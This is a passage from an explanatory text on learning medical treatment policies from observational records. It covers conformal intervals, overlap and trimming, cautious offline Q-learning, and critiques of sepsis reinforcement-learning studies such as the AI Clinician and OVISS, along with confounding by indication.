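The ranges so far concern averages, whereas *conformal prediction* produces an interval for one patient's outcome. Suppose a model predicts days in hospital for 99 patients on AB who were held out of its training data. The analyst sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 4 days. If the model predicts 10 days for a new patient, the interval is 6 to 14 days. If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in that order, so the interval contains the actual outcome with a probability of at least 90%. This is true however poor the model is, although a poor model gives wide intervals.

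The guarantee is *marginal*, meaning it holds on average over patients. Intervals can satisfy it even if they are right for 95% of ordinary patients but only 45% of an unusual tenth. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) gives more weight to patients similar to the one being assessed, and its guarantee is exact for the average over this neighbourhood of similar patients. Coverage for a particular kind of patient also depends on how much the prediction errors vary within the neighbourhood.

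Patients who received a combination usually differ from those who didn't, so the new patient may not come from the same population as the 99. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) notes that unadjusted intervals then lose their guarantee. The usual correction gives each error an importance weight. According to *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026), the average guarantee is exact again if the analyst knows the correct weights.

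Conformal intervals need support because of those weights. Suppose the 99 recipients each had a propensity of 50%, and so a weight of 2, while the new patient's propensity for the combination is 1%, for a weight of 100. The new patient's unknown error then accounts for 100 of the 298 units of weight, or about a third. A 90% interval can leave out at most a tenth of the weight, so it has to include every possible length of stay, which makes it valid but useless. The method cannot be applied to ABC at all, because there are no recipients whose errors the analyst could sort. Errors from patients on AB, AC and BC would not reflect a mistake about $\theta$.

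Comparing two treatments for the same patient is harder still. A method by Lei and Candès combines a 95% interval for each treatment into a 90% interval for the difference. If the intervals are 6 to 14 days on AB and 4 to 13 days on another combination, the patient's time on the other combination could be anywhere from 10 days shorter to 7 days longer than on AB. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) shows that overlap and no unmeasured confounding are not enough to guarantee informative intervals for such differences. Lei and Candès's method also needs propensities that are known or accurately estimated.

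Intervals of this kind can be wide even when the averages are known exactly, because people vary a great deal. Their width is therefore not a reason to reject a ranking, but the intervals are also a poor tool for making one.

### Changing the question

An analyst can ask a question that the data can answer instead of accepting a wide range. *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2021) compares ways of doing this, using health records of people with diabetes and colon cancer to study whether the diabetes drug metformin affects the cancer's return. Doctors generally avoid prescribing metformin to people with severe kidney disease, so some of these patients have essentially no chance of receiving it.

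The following figures are invented to show how far the answers can differ. In this example, a negative effect means fewer recurrences, and there is no unmeasured confounding.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share who take metformin | Effect on recurrence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe kidney disease | 10% | 0% | unknown |
| Several other illnesses | 30% | 50% | −2 |
| Otherwise healthy | 60% | 95% | −6 |

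If 30% of the patients with kidney disease have a recurrence without metformin, the drug could change their recurrence rate by anything from −30 to +70 percentage points. The average effect on all patients is therefore between −7.2 and +2.8 percentage points.

Trimming the kidney patients gives an average effect of −4.7 for the 90% of patients who can take the drug. Many analysts also drop everyone whose propensity is below 10% or above 90%. That removes the otherwise healthy group too, and the average effect becomes −2 for the remaining 30% of patients.

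*Overlap weights* keep every patient but multiply each one's influence by the propensity times one minus the propensity. This product is highest when the propensity is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. The estimate is −3.1, and nearly three quarters of the weight falls on the patients with several other illnesses. This estimate describes patients whose doctors might have chosen either option. Studying them is sensible if the purpose is to help doctors with difficult choices, but a doctor can't easily recognise which patients belong to this group.

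An analyst can also estimate the effect of a *shift* in prescribing. Suppose doctors doubled each patient's odds of receiving metformin. The share on the drug would rise from 50% to 67% among patients with several other illnesses and from 95% to 97% among the otherwise healthy. It would stay at zero for patients with kidney disease, because their odds are zero to begin with. Recurrence would fall by about 0.2 points, averaged over all patients, of whom only 6.5% would change treatment. A health service may want this estimate to judge what a modest change in guidelines would achieve.

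All these answers are correct, and they range from −0.2 to −4.7. If a report gives only "the effect of metformin", readers can't tell which of them it gives.

Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) object that changing the population can make a study less useful to policymakers, because they are responsible for people the estimate no longer describes. This objection is strongest when a gap is due to chance. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, give the example of a dataset that happens to contain no Hispanic patients over 60 on one of two drugs. Leaving these patients out makes little sense, because such patients will receive the drug in future. Trimming is easier to justify when a contraindication causes the gap.

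Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the whole population and let the uncertainty grow where overlap is poor. Their Gaussian process model assumes that patients with similar characteristics have similar treatment effects. In the simplest case there is one treated and one untreated patient, a distance $d$ apart. The variance of the estimated effect for the untreated patient is

$$\eta^2\left[1-\frac{\eta^2}{\sigma^2+\eta^2}\,e^{-(d/\ell)^2}\right],$$

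where $\eta$ is the standard deviation of plausible effects before any data, $\sigma$ is the noise in the outcome and $\ell$ is the distance over which effects stay similar. If $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are both 10 points, the standard deviation is 7.1 points when the two patients are identical, 9.0 when they are a distance $\ell$ apart and almost 10 when they are far apart. However remote the patient, it never exceeds the 10 points assumed at the start. Zhu and colleagues let the data influence $\eta$ and $\ell$, but those data come mostly from patients with better overlap.

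### Shifting doses

Shifts are especially common in studies of continuous exposures. *Effects of projected increases in heat exposure on linguistic development* examines how two-year-olds' language might develop in a warmer climate. The researchers considered only temperature rises that were plausible given the data, which excluded the extreme ones in high-emission scenarios. They also calculated how likely each child's shifted exposure was relative to the actual one, and capped extreme ratios. The result applies to moderate warming and doesn't extend to families in a much hotter future.

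In their analysis, Bao and Schomaker assign each patient the target dose if it is within the supported range for that patient, and the nearest supported dose otherwise. Suppose the target is a blood concentration of 4 mg/L of an HIV drug, and the records support concentrations only up to 3 mg/L for children who break the drug down quickly. The analysis assigns these children 3 mg/L and the others 4 mg/L.

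This keeps every patient and stays close to the original question, but the resulting dose-response curve is easy to misread. As the target dose rises, more patients receive a dose below it. Once the target is above every patient's supported range, the curve goes flat because nobody's assigned dose changes any more. A reader could mistake the flat curve for a sign that the drug has reached its full effect.

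None of these changes helps to rank ABC in the original clinic. Trimming the data to patients with some chance of receiving ABC leaves nobody, and doubling the odds of receiving it leaves them at zero. ABC could be replaced with the nearest supported combination, perhaps AB, but the 58% would then describe AB rather than ABC.

### Learning algorithms that avoid the unknown

An algorithm that searches for the best policy can't give a range for every combination, so it needs a built-in way to handle missing data cautiously. Three widely used versions of Q-learning do this in different ways.

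Batch-constrained Q-learning estimates how often clinicians chose each action in each state and excludes the rare ones. A typical rule keeps an action only if its estimated frequency is at least 30% of the most common action's. If doctors gave AB to 50% of similar patients, AC to 30% and BC to 10%, the algorithm would choose between AB and AC and exclude BC, which was given only 20% as often as AB.

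*Conservative* Q-learning leaves every action available but lowers the scores of actions that the records don't support. For each recorded state $s$ and action $a_i$, it adds a penalty to the usual regression error:

$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_i)\Big].$$

The first term lowers all the scores, and the highest ones most. The second raises the score of the action the patient received. For common actions, the two effects roughly cancel. No recorded patient received ABC, so the penalty only lowers its score. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

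Implicit Q-learning never scores an unrecorded action during training. It estimates the value of the next state from recorded actions alone, rather than taking the largest score over all actions. To do this, it uses a regression that penalises guesses that are too low more than guesses that are too high. Suppose half the patients in a state received an action scored 58 and half received an action scored 50. If low guesses count nine times as much as high ones, the estimate is 57.2, which is closer to the better action's score than the average of 54 is. The final policy then imitates the recorded actions that scored above this estimate.

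All three protections can fail when the model treats a combination as a set of separate components. In the clinic, multiplying component propensities gives 8% for ABC and 19% for no treatment. ABC would pass the batch-constrained test because 8% is more than 30% of the highest figure for any option, 19%. An additive conservative model can't lower ABC's score without distorting the scores of recorded combinations. If an implicit policy imitates patients on AB, AC and BC equally but chooses each drug separately, it will give each drug two thirds of the time and all three to 30% of patients. These protections work only if the algorithm checks support for the whole combination.

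### Choosing by the lower bound

Another approach subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each policy's estimated value. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, choose

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\big[\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)\big],$$

where $R(\pi)$ is large enough that, with high probability, no policy's estimate is off by more than its own margin. Policies that rely on rare treatments have noisy estimates and therefore large margins.

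In the earlier example of the winner's curse, a rare combination was 10 points worse than its 19 rivals, but its estimate had a standard error of 20 points, compared with 2 for each of the others. It still ranked first about a quarter of the time. If the clinic subtracts two standard errors from each estimate before sorting, the rare combination ranks first less than 1% of the time.

Jin and colleagues prove that the gap between the chosen policy and the best one depends on how well the records support the best policy. Inferior policies can have very poor support without weakening this guarantee, because a large margin only makes the algorithm less likely to choose them. Older guarantees required good support for every treatment under consideration. However, the new guarantee requires the analyst to know the propensities. That is realistic for an experiment or a website that assigns options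 by a programmed rule, but hospital records don't contain them. The guarantee is also weak when the best policy lacks support.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) applies the same caution to individual patients. Its policy chooses the treatment whose worst outcome, among those in its prediction set, is least bad. If the set for ABC has to contain every possible outcome, the policy can choose ABC only if every other treatment's set also contains the worst possible outcome.

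For doses, *Reliable Off-Policy Learning for Dosage Combinations* (2023) presents one of several methods that steer the learned policy towards well-supported treatments. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to actions so varied that almost none occurs twice, such as written messages. They sort the recorded actions into a few groups, learn which group suits which situation, and allow only groups that the existing system uses often enough in that situation. To produce a message, they have the existing system generate candidates until one falls in the chosen group.

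The last step matters for combinations of care. Suppose the clinic's groups are "fewer than two drugs" and "at least two drugs". Patients in the second group had an average recovery rate of 56%, compared with 50.3% under the lottery as a whole. If the clinic moves everyone to the second group and draws AB, AC or BC in the old proportions, 56% will recover. If it uses ABC instead, which also contains at least two drugs, the 56% no longer applies, and the true rate would be 44% if $\theta$ is −20. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that drawing from the existing system removes this gap. They tested the method on generated text, where it is easy to produce another candidate. A hospital would have to draw from the recorded treatments of similar patients instead. Because the grouping is coarse, the policy reaches 56%, while AB alone would give 58%.

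### What caution costs

A method that avoids unsupported combinations can't discover that one of those combinations is better than the care it recommends. If $\theta$ is 0, ABC cures 64% of patients, but such a method would recommend AB, and six fewer patients in every hundred would recover. The loss would never appear in the records, because everyone would keep receiving AB.

Rare combinations have a milder form of this problem. Subtracting two standard errors protects patients from a bad rare combination, but it also makes a good one less likely to be picked. If the rare combination in the example with twenty combinations were actually 10 points better than the others instead of 10 points worse, sorting by the estimates would pick it about 62% of the time. After the clinic subtracts two standard errors, it would be picked about 7% of the time.

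If recovery rates change smoothly with age, a cautious policy can go a little beyond the data. Suppose the clinic had tried ABC on patients up to age 60, and recovery could fall by at most half a percentage point per year of age after that. ABC would then cure at least 58% of patients at each age up to 68, so a worst-case rule would give ABC to patients up to 68 and AB to older ones. The clinic can't extend its conclusions this way to a combination that nobody received unless it makes an assumption about the treatments themselves. Steier advises analysts with poor coverage to report intervals and wait for more data before putting a new policy into use.

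A clinic can also be careful by minimising its maximum regret, the most it could lose by making the wrong choice. Suppose again that ABC cures between 55% and 66% of patients, while AB cures 58%. Under the worst-case rule, the clinic would pick AB, because 58% is more than 55%. But AB could be up to 8 points worse than ABC, while ABC could be at most 3 points worse than AB, so a clinic minimising its maximum regret would pick ABC. Both rules use the same range, so the choice between them depends on which mistake the clinic and its patients consider worse.

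## What happened when policies were learned from intensive-care records?

The invented clinic makes one decision per patient and assigns treatments by lottery. In intensive care, doctors repeatedly choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for septic patients based on how ill each patient looks. Researchers have used records of those choices to learn new policies and to test them.

### The AI Clinician

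Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician from MIMIC-III and published it in 2018. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into the 750 patient groups and 25 dose combinations described earlier. For each group and combination, they estimated the chance that a patient would be in each of the 750 groups four hours later, about 14 million probabilities in all. They then used an algorithm called *policy iteration* to search for the best policy. It starts with any policy, calculates how patients in each group would fare under it, switches every group to its highest-scoring combination, and repeats until nothing changes.

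There are few records for a table of this size. A similar dataset used by Gottesman and colleagues contains 19,275 patients with an average of 13 blocks each, or about 250,000 blocks. If these were spread evenly, each pair of group and combination would have about 13 blocks, but doctors choose some combinations far more often than others. The AI Clinician's developers therefore barred the algorithm from choosing combinations that doctors had rarely used for a group.

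Komorowski and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times and kept the policy with the highest estimated value. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that its value was "on average reliably higher" than the clinicians'. A second database, from other hospitals, also supported the policy, since mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched those the AI Clinician would have chosen.

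### Two doubtful kinds of evidence

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, examined both kinds of evidence in May 2018, before the AI Clinician article appeared. They tested a policy of the same design, but not the AI Clinician itself.

For each of 50 random splits, the researchers learned the policy from 80% of the patients and estimated its value on the rest. Unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The learned model's own estimate reached about 70. Because later rewards counted for less, a value of 50 would mean that no patient died, and 70 would mean that patients also left intensive care in about half the usual time.

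Weighted importance sampling gave more believable values, but it ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, including the doctors'. Only patients who received neither fluid nor vasopressor had non-zero weight under that policy, and they were at low risk to begin with. Policies for long, complicated illnesses were also evaluated on patients who had short ones. Under the learned policy, the 25 test patients with non-zero weight had stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always giving the doctors' most common combination matched only 167 of the 3,855 test patients, and those 167 stayed for six blocks on average.

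The recommendations also depended on non-medical choices about how to group patients. Gottesman and colleagues first sorted patients into 100 groups. When they formed the groups again from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. When they used 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

Comparing the policy's doses with the doses doctors gave provided no better evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the two doses and found a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They drew the same plot for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone, and both produced the same U shape. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. If a policy never treats anyone, the gap is the dose the doctor gave, and doctors give higher doses to sicker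 patients, so mortality rises with the gap. The other two curves look similar because all but the highest of the five dose levels are close to zero on the scale of the plot.

### The no-drug policy and the developers' reply

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's own results, where a policy of giving no drugs had outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 repetitions. They also rebuilt the method with one-hour blocks, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. Of these very sick patients, 40% died, and the best learned policy had an estimated value equivalent to 30% mortality. Yet that policy recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure was below the usual target for much of a 15-hour period.

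Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Several of their answers are convincing. The rebuilt policy was a different model, trained on a small and selected group, so its advice for one patient is weak evidence about the AI Clinician. They had deliberately rewarded survival instead of blood pressure, because treatments that improve such short-term measures have sometimes worsened survival. They also rejected Jeter and colleagues' calculation that 83.5% of patients in the second database had sepsis. The figure falls to about 10.4% when patients with no sign of infection are included.

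Their reply about support is only partly reassuring. Doctors had given the recommended combination more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 groups, but 5% of the time or less in the other 237, nearly a third. In a dataset of 250,000 blocks, the average group has about 330, and 5% of those is about 17. A death rate of 22% estimated from 17 cases has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that weighted importance sampling had scored the no-drug policy on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's score had not been raised in the same way, because the AI Clinician would then have recommended no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. But its recommendations came from the table of probabilities. Importance sampling was used afterwards, to score the finished policies and choose among them. Even when a policy recommends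 plenty of treatment, its score can still come from the unusual patients whose doctors happened to agree with it throughout.

The reply also reports that Komorowski and colleagues tested the table by using it to simulate 2.5 million courses of illness under the doctors' policy. Of the simulated patients, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. This tested the table's predictions for the care that doctors gave. The clinic's additive model would pass a similar test on its seven observed groups even if its prediction for ABC were wrong.

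The developers called their work a proof of concept and wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

### When to add vasopressin

Later work focused on a narrower decision in treating septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Patients usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors can add a second one, vasopressin, but have little guidance on when to do so. In the OVISS study, published as *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for deciding every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin or wait.

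A rule for when to start vasopressin came from the records of 3,608 patients in California and was tested on those of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. In those hospitals, following the rule would have meant starting vasopressin far more often than doctors did, and in patients who were less ill.

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since the start of shock (median) | 5 | 4 |
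| Norepinephrine dose at that time (median, µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure score at that time (median, out of 24) | 9 | 7 |

When there are two options instead of 25, both are common in the records, but the amount of data on each still depends on the kind of patient. At least 5,698 of the 10,217 patients never received vasopressin even though the rule would have started it, so their records don't show how they would have fared with it.

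Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's value at 31 reward points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In 628 Californian patients whom the researchers had held back, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 review on a website that appraises intensive-care research, death subtracts 20 points, each hour of survival adds 1, and improvements in blood pressure, organ function and other measures add between 1 and 3. On death and hours survived alone, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44.

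The review also points out that the learning method could choose vasopressin without penalty in situations where no doctor had used it. The method used none of the protections described earlier, such as batch-constrained or conservative Q-learning.

Allowing an algorithm to choose only one treatment can lead it to overuse that treatment. Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, and it ventilated them noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could give. The overuse disappeared once the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors. The OVISS rule likewise controls only vasopressin, and it gives the drug to almost three times as many patients as doctors do. Doctors may really be underusing vasopressin, but the study's design could also have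 produced this result.

### What agreement with a rule can show

OVISS estimated the effect on deaths in a separate analysis. For each hour, Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether the doctors' action matched the rule's. After adjustment for recorded characteristics, agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it at some point, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. Doctors also agreed with the rule in any hour when it didn't recommend the drug and they didn't give it. The odds ratio therefore doesn't compare patients treated by the rule with patients treated another way.

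Agreement can also be associated with better survival without causing it. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on anyone, and each patient's whole stay is classed as either matching the rule or not. Half of all patients are in attentive units, where 34% die and care matches the rule for 60% of patients. The other half are in less attentive units, where 46% die and care matches the rule for 20%. Then 37% of the patients whose care matched the rule die, compared with 42% of the others. The odds ratio is 0.81, the same as in OVISS, even though the drug does nothing in this example. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

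They checked for this kind of confounding in several ways, including the *E-value*, which measures how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result away. Theirs was 1.46, meaning that the factor would have to be linked to both agreement and death by a risk ratio of at least 1.46. One link can be weaker if the other is stronger, as in the example, where death is only 1.35 times as common in the less attentive units but agreement is three times as common in the attentive ones. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, 0.91. A confounder would not have to be very strong to reach either figure.

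Adjusting for hospital and unit characteristics should remove part of any difference in attentiveness. In the largest external dataset, the odds ratio after this adjustment was 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01).

Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked for associations that should not exist. Agreement with the OVISS rule had no clear association with whether patients died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). But attentive units would prevent deaths in odd and even hours alike, so this test could not have detected the effect of attentiveness. A more useful test replaced the rule with a fixed one that starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins. Attentive units should also match an early fixed rule more often, yet agreement with it was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This counts against attentiveness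 as the explanation. It also raises doubt about the OVISS rule, because if early vasopressin helps most patients, the fixed rule should have shown some benefit too.

The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks, gave the parts of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 per hour. The Bottom Line notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, though a rule that selects patients individually might do better. It favours updating the algorithm and then testing such a model in practice, with a person checking its decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

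### A language model that proposes treatments

In 2026, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* applied a language model to the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The model reads a patient's measurements as text and makes eight proposals, each a combination that doctors would be likely to choose. A separate neural network trained on outcomes then picks the proposal it scores highest, favoring those on which its two internal estimates roughly agree. Another language model writes a justification after the choice is made, so a fluent justification is not evidence that the treatment is right.

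The researchers tested the system on 500 patients from MIMIC-III, scoring results on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. They compared it with the doctors, random treatment and a policy modelled on the AI Clinician.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation | Effective sample size (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Language-model system | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
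| AI Clinician style | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

For the last two policies, a single patient had nearly all the weight by the end of the stay, so the estimates are erratic. The doubly robust estimate for random treatment is lower than it would be if every patient died. For the AI Clinician-style policy, one estimator gives a value far below the doctors' and the other gives one above it.

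The language-model system's effective sample size is hardly better, and one patient carries two thirds of the weight. The additive sepsis model described earlier had an effective sample size of about 178 out of 2,894. The language-model system's advantage over the doctors was 0.214 on the doubly robust estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The difference in fitted Q-evaluation accounts for 0.118 of this, and the weighted correction for the other 0.096. Taken literally, a value of 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients die instead of 15%, assuming stays of the recorded length.

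The researchers conclude that their figures are estimates of discounted outcomes under a particular evaluation method, not treatment effects or changes in mortality, and that clinical use would first require a prospective study. When they replaced the language model with a small network trained to imitate doctors, the selection step raised the estimated value by a similar amount, so the estimated gain came from that step. Before selection, even the imitating network had an effective sample size of only 2.5.

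For 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, the researchers blended each policy with the doctors' own to avoid extreme weights. The system's advantage was then 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This comparison is more trustworthy, but it concerns a policy closer to usual care. It also covers only the vasopressor dose, so it provides no evidence about combinations with fluid.

### Combinations created by the clock

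All these systems divide continuous care into blocks of time, and the length of a block affects which combinations appear in the records. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, ran the same analysis on 18,377 stays with blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. They coded each block as one of 25 combinations, based on the total fluid volume and highest vasopressor dose in that block.

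Suppose a patient receives a litre of fluid in the first hour, but it doesn't help enough, so the doctor starts a vasopressor at 0.25 µg/kg/min in the fourth hour. If the record is divided into one-hour blocks, Sun and Tang's scale gives the highest level of fluid alone, then two hours without treatment, then the second-highest level of vasopressor alone. If the four hours are treated as one block, the scale gives the second-highest level of both together, although the patient never received them in the same hour. A hospital following a policy that recommended this combination might give 250 mL of fluid an hour with the vasopressor running throughout, which differs from the treatment this patient received.

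Counting the patients who received every treatment in a combination can make the combination look supported by the data, even if doctors only gave the treatments one after another. This risk is considerable in sepsis, where doctors often give vasopressors because fluids have failed.

Shorter blocks represent care more faithfully, but they add decisions to every stay, which shrinks the effective sample size. The table shows Sun and Tang's results for policies learned and tested with the same block length, on roughly 2,750 test stays. The value is on a scale where 100 means everyone survives, and the doctors scored 94.1.

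| Block length | Effective sample size | Estimated value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.1) |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1 (92.0 to 95.7) |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned from one-hour and two-hour blocks were the best and most stable overall. That held when they used one fixed model of the doctors' behaviour during learning, but not when they used a neural network. All four intervals include the doctors' score, so the table doesn't show that any of these policies would save lives. The learned policies also used treatments in very different proportions than the doctors did, which Sun and Tang say may limit their clinical use.

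### When cause and effect share a block

Long blocks can also make cause and effect look reversed. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure plummets and who recovers after receiving a vasopressor, all within four hours. The summary of that block may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and a model could learn from it to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

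One remedy is to describe the patient by measurements from the previous block. *Off by a Beat*, a 2026 study of sepsis models, recommends this, according to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026). But this remedy creates the opposite error, because the fall in blood pressure now belongs to the block in which the patient received the vasopressor and so looks like a result of the drug.

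Frost and colleagues measured how often a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell into the same time block. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients, they found 39,342 occasions when staff raised the insulin dose after a high reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and about 2,000 when staff lowered or stopped it after a low reading. In more than 70% of these cases, the reading and the change fell into the same block. This is about what one would expect, since a 14-minute gap fits within a one-hour block 77% of the time and within a four-hour block 94% of the time.

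Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients, in which they could measure how well any policy worked. Decisions were due at irregular intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. They trained three algorithms on data with the original timings and on versions of the same data grouped into blocks of time. With four-hour blocks, every algorithm did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on the original timings. Two of the three, conservative and implicit Q-learning, are designed to stay close to recorded actions, but that gives little protection when the blocks have distorted the record of those actions.

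Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the failure. On blocked data, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved, even though the evaluation started from patients who were not in the algorithms' training data. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on data with the original timings.

The trial involved a single drug, and its decision times were random, whereas doctors tend to act when a patient gets worse. The effect could therefore be much larger or smaller for fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Putting data into regular time intervals is widespread. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies, of which 43 had done this and only three had tested their models prospectively in patients.

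Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original decision times and discounting rewards by the actual elapsed time. This leaves fewer patients who received each combination, because a vasopressor started ten minutes after fluid and one started three hours after it become different treatments. Four-hour blocks often count them as the same combination, which makes it look better supported by the data than either treatment is.

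## How can differences between patients pass for effects of treatment?

The heart transplants described earlier looked harmful because doctors had favoured patients in critical condition. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, because the reason for prescribing a treatment, its indication, also affects the outcome.

### When sicker patients get the better combination

Suppose the invented clinic stops assigning care by lottery, and its doctors choose between AB and ABC for each of 1,000 patients. ABC raises every patient's chance of recovery by 6 percentage points, but the doctors give it mainly to the severely ill.

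| Patients | Recovered on AB | Recovered on ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 280 of 400 (70%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |
| Severe illness | 40 of 100 (40%) | 184 of 400 (46%) |
| All | 320 of 500 (64%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |

ABC is better in both groups but looks 12 points worse overall. If the records include severity, an analyst can compare patients within each severity group and work out that 61% of all patients would recover on ABC and 55% on AB. If the records omit severity, the analyst sees only the last row and ranks AB first.

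Every patient here had at least a 20% chance of receiving either combination, but this good support does not prevent the error, just as it did not in the earlier example of patients with help at home.

A policy learned from the last row would give everyone AB. Off-policy evaluation on the same records would estimate that 64% of patients recover under this policy, compared with 58% under the doctors' own choices. In fact only 55% would recover, 3 points fewer than under the doctors. If the doctors had instead reserved ABC for mild cases, the algorithm would have chosen ABC and overestimated its recovery rate. The algorithm picks whichever option looks best in the records, so confounding in either direction tends to exaggerate its advantage over doctors.

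*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses hormone replacement therapy as a real example. In a large observational study, women who took it had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers stopped the hormone arm early because heart disease was more common in it. The paper adds that insurance claims are especially prone to confounding because they contain diagnostic codes but not doctors' notes on severity. CaML, the model of drug pairs described earlier, learned from such claims.

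In Rhee's stroke registry, among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, the recurrence rate was about 1 percentage point higher for those on anticoagulants, even after adjustment for recorded characteristics. Rhee warns against concluding that the drugs did harm. The treated patients had had more severe strokes, and only 527 untreated patients were available for comparison.

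Sometimes the missing information is the purpose of care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, not because the patient's blood pressure has recovered. A falling dose can therefore precede either death or recovery, but the records don't label the move to comfort care. A model that treats both cases as the same decision may badly misjudge the effect of lowering the dose.

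### A stroke policy that seemed to beat doctors

Rhee's main analysis tested whether an algorithm could choose among the six drug strategies better than doctors do. It began with five families of algorithms: the three cautious forms of Q-learning described earlier, a network that imitates doctors, and the Decision Transformer, which treats choosing a treatment as predicting the next item in a sequence. None showed a clear improvement over the doctors. Rhee then trained one version of conservative Q-learning on 44,894 patients, using several rewards, so the results below come from a single algorithm.

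The outcome was the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One Rankin point equals about 0.167 on the reward scale. The table shows fitted Q-evaluation's estimate of the policy's gain over the doctors.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
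| Disability relative to prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Disability relative to prognosis, with the same penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Disability and early worsening, both relative to prognosis | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

The first gain is barely significant (p = 0.048) and would not remain so after correction for the 14 reward designs in the study. The second would (p = 0.0002), but it is only 0.0101, or about 0.06 of a Rankin point, and Rhee takes a whole point as the smallest difference that matters clinically. A reader could easily mistake the second gain's statistical significance for proof that the algorithm beats doctors.

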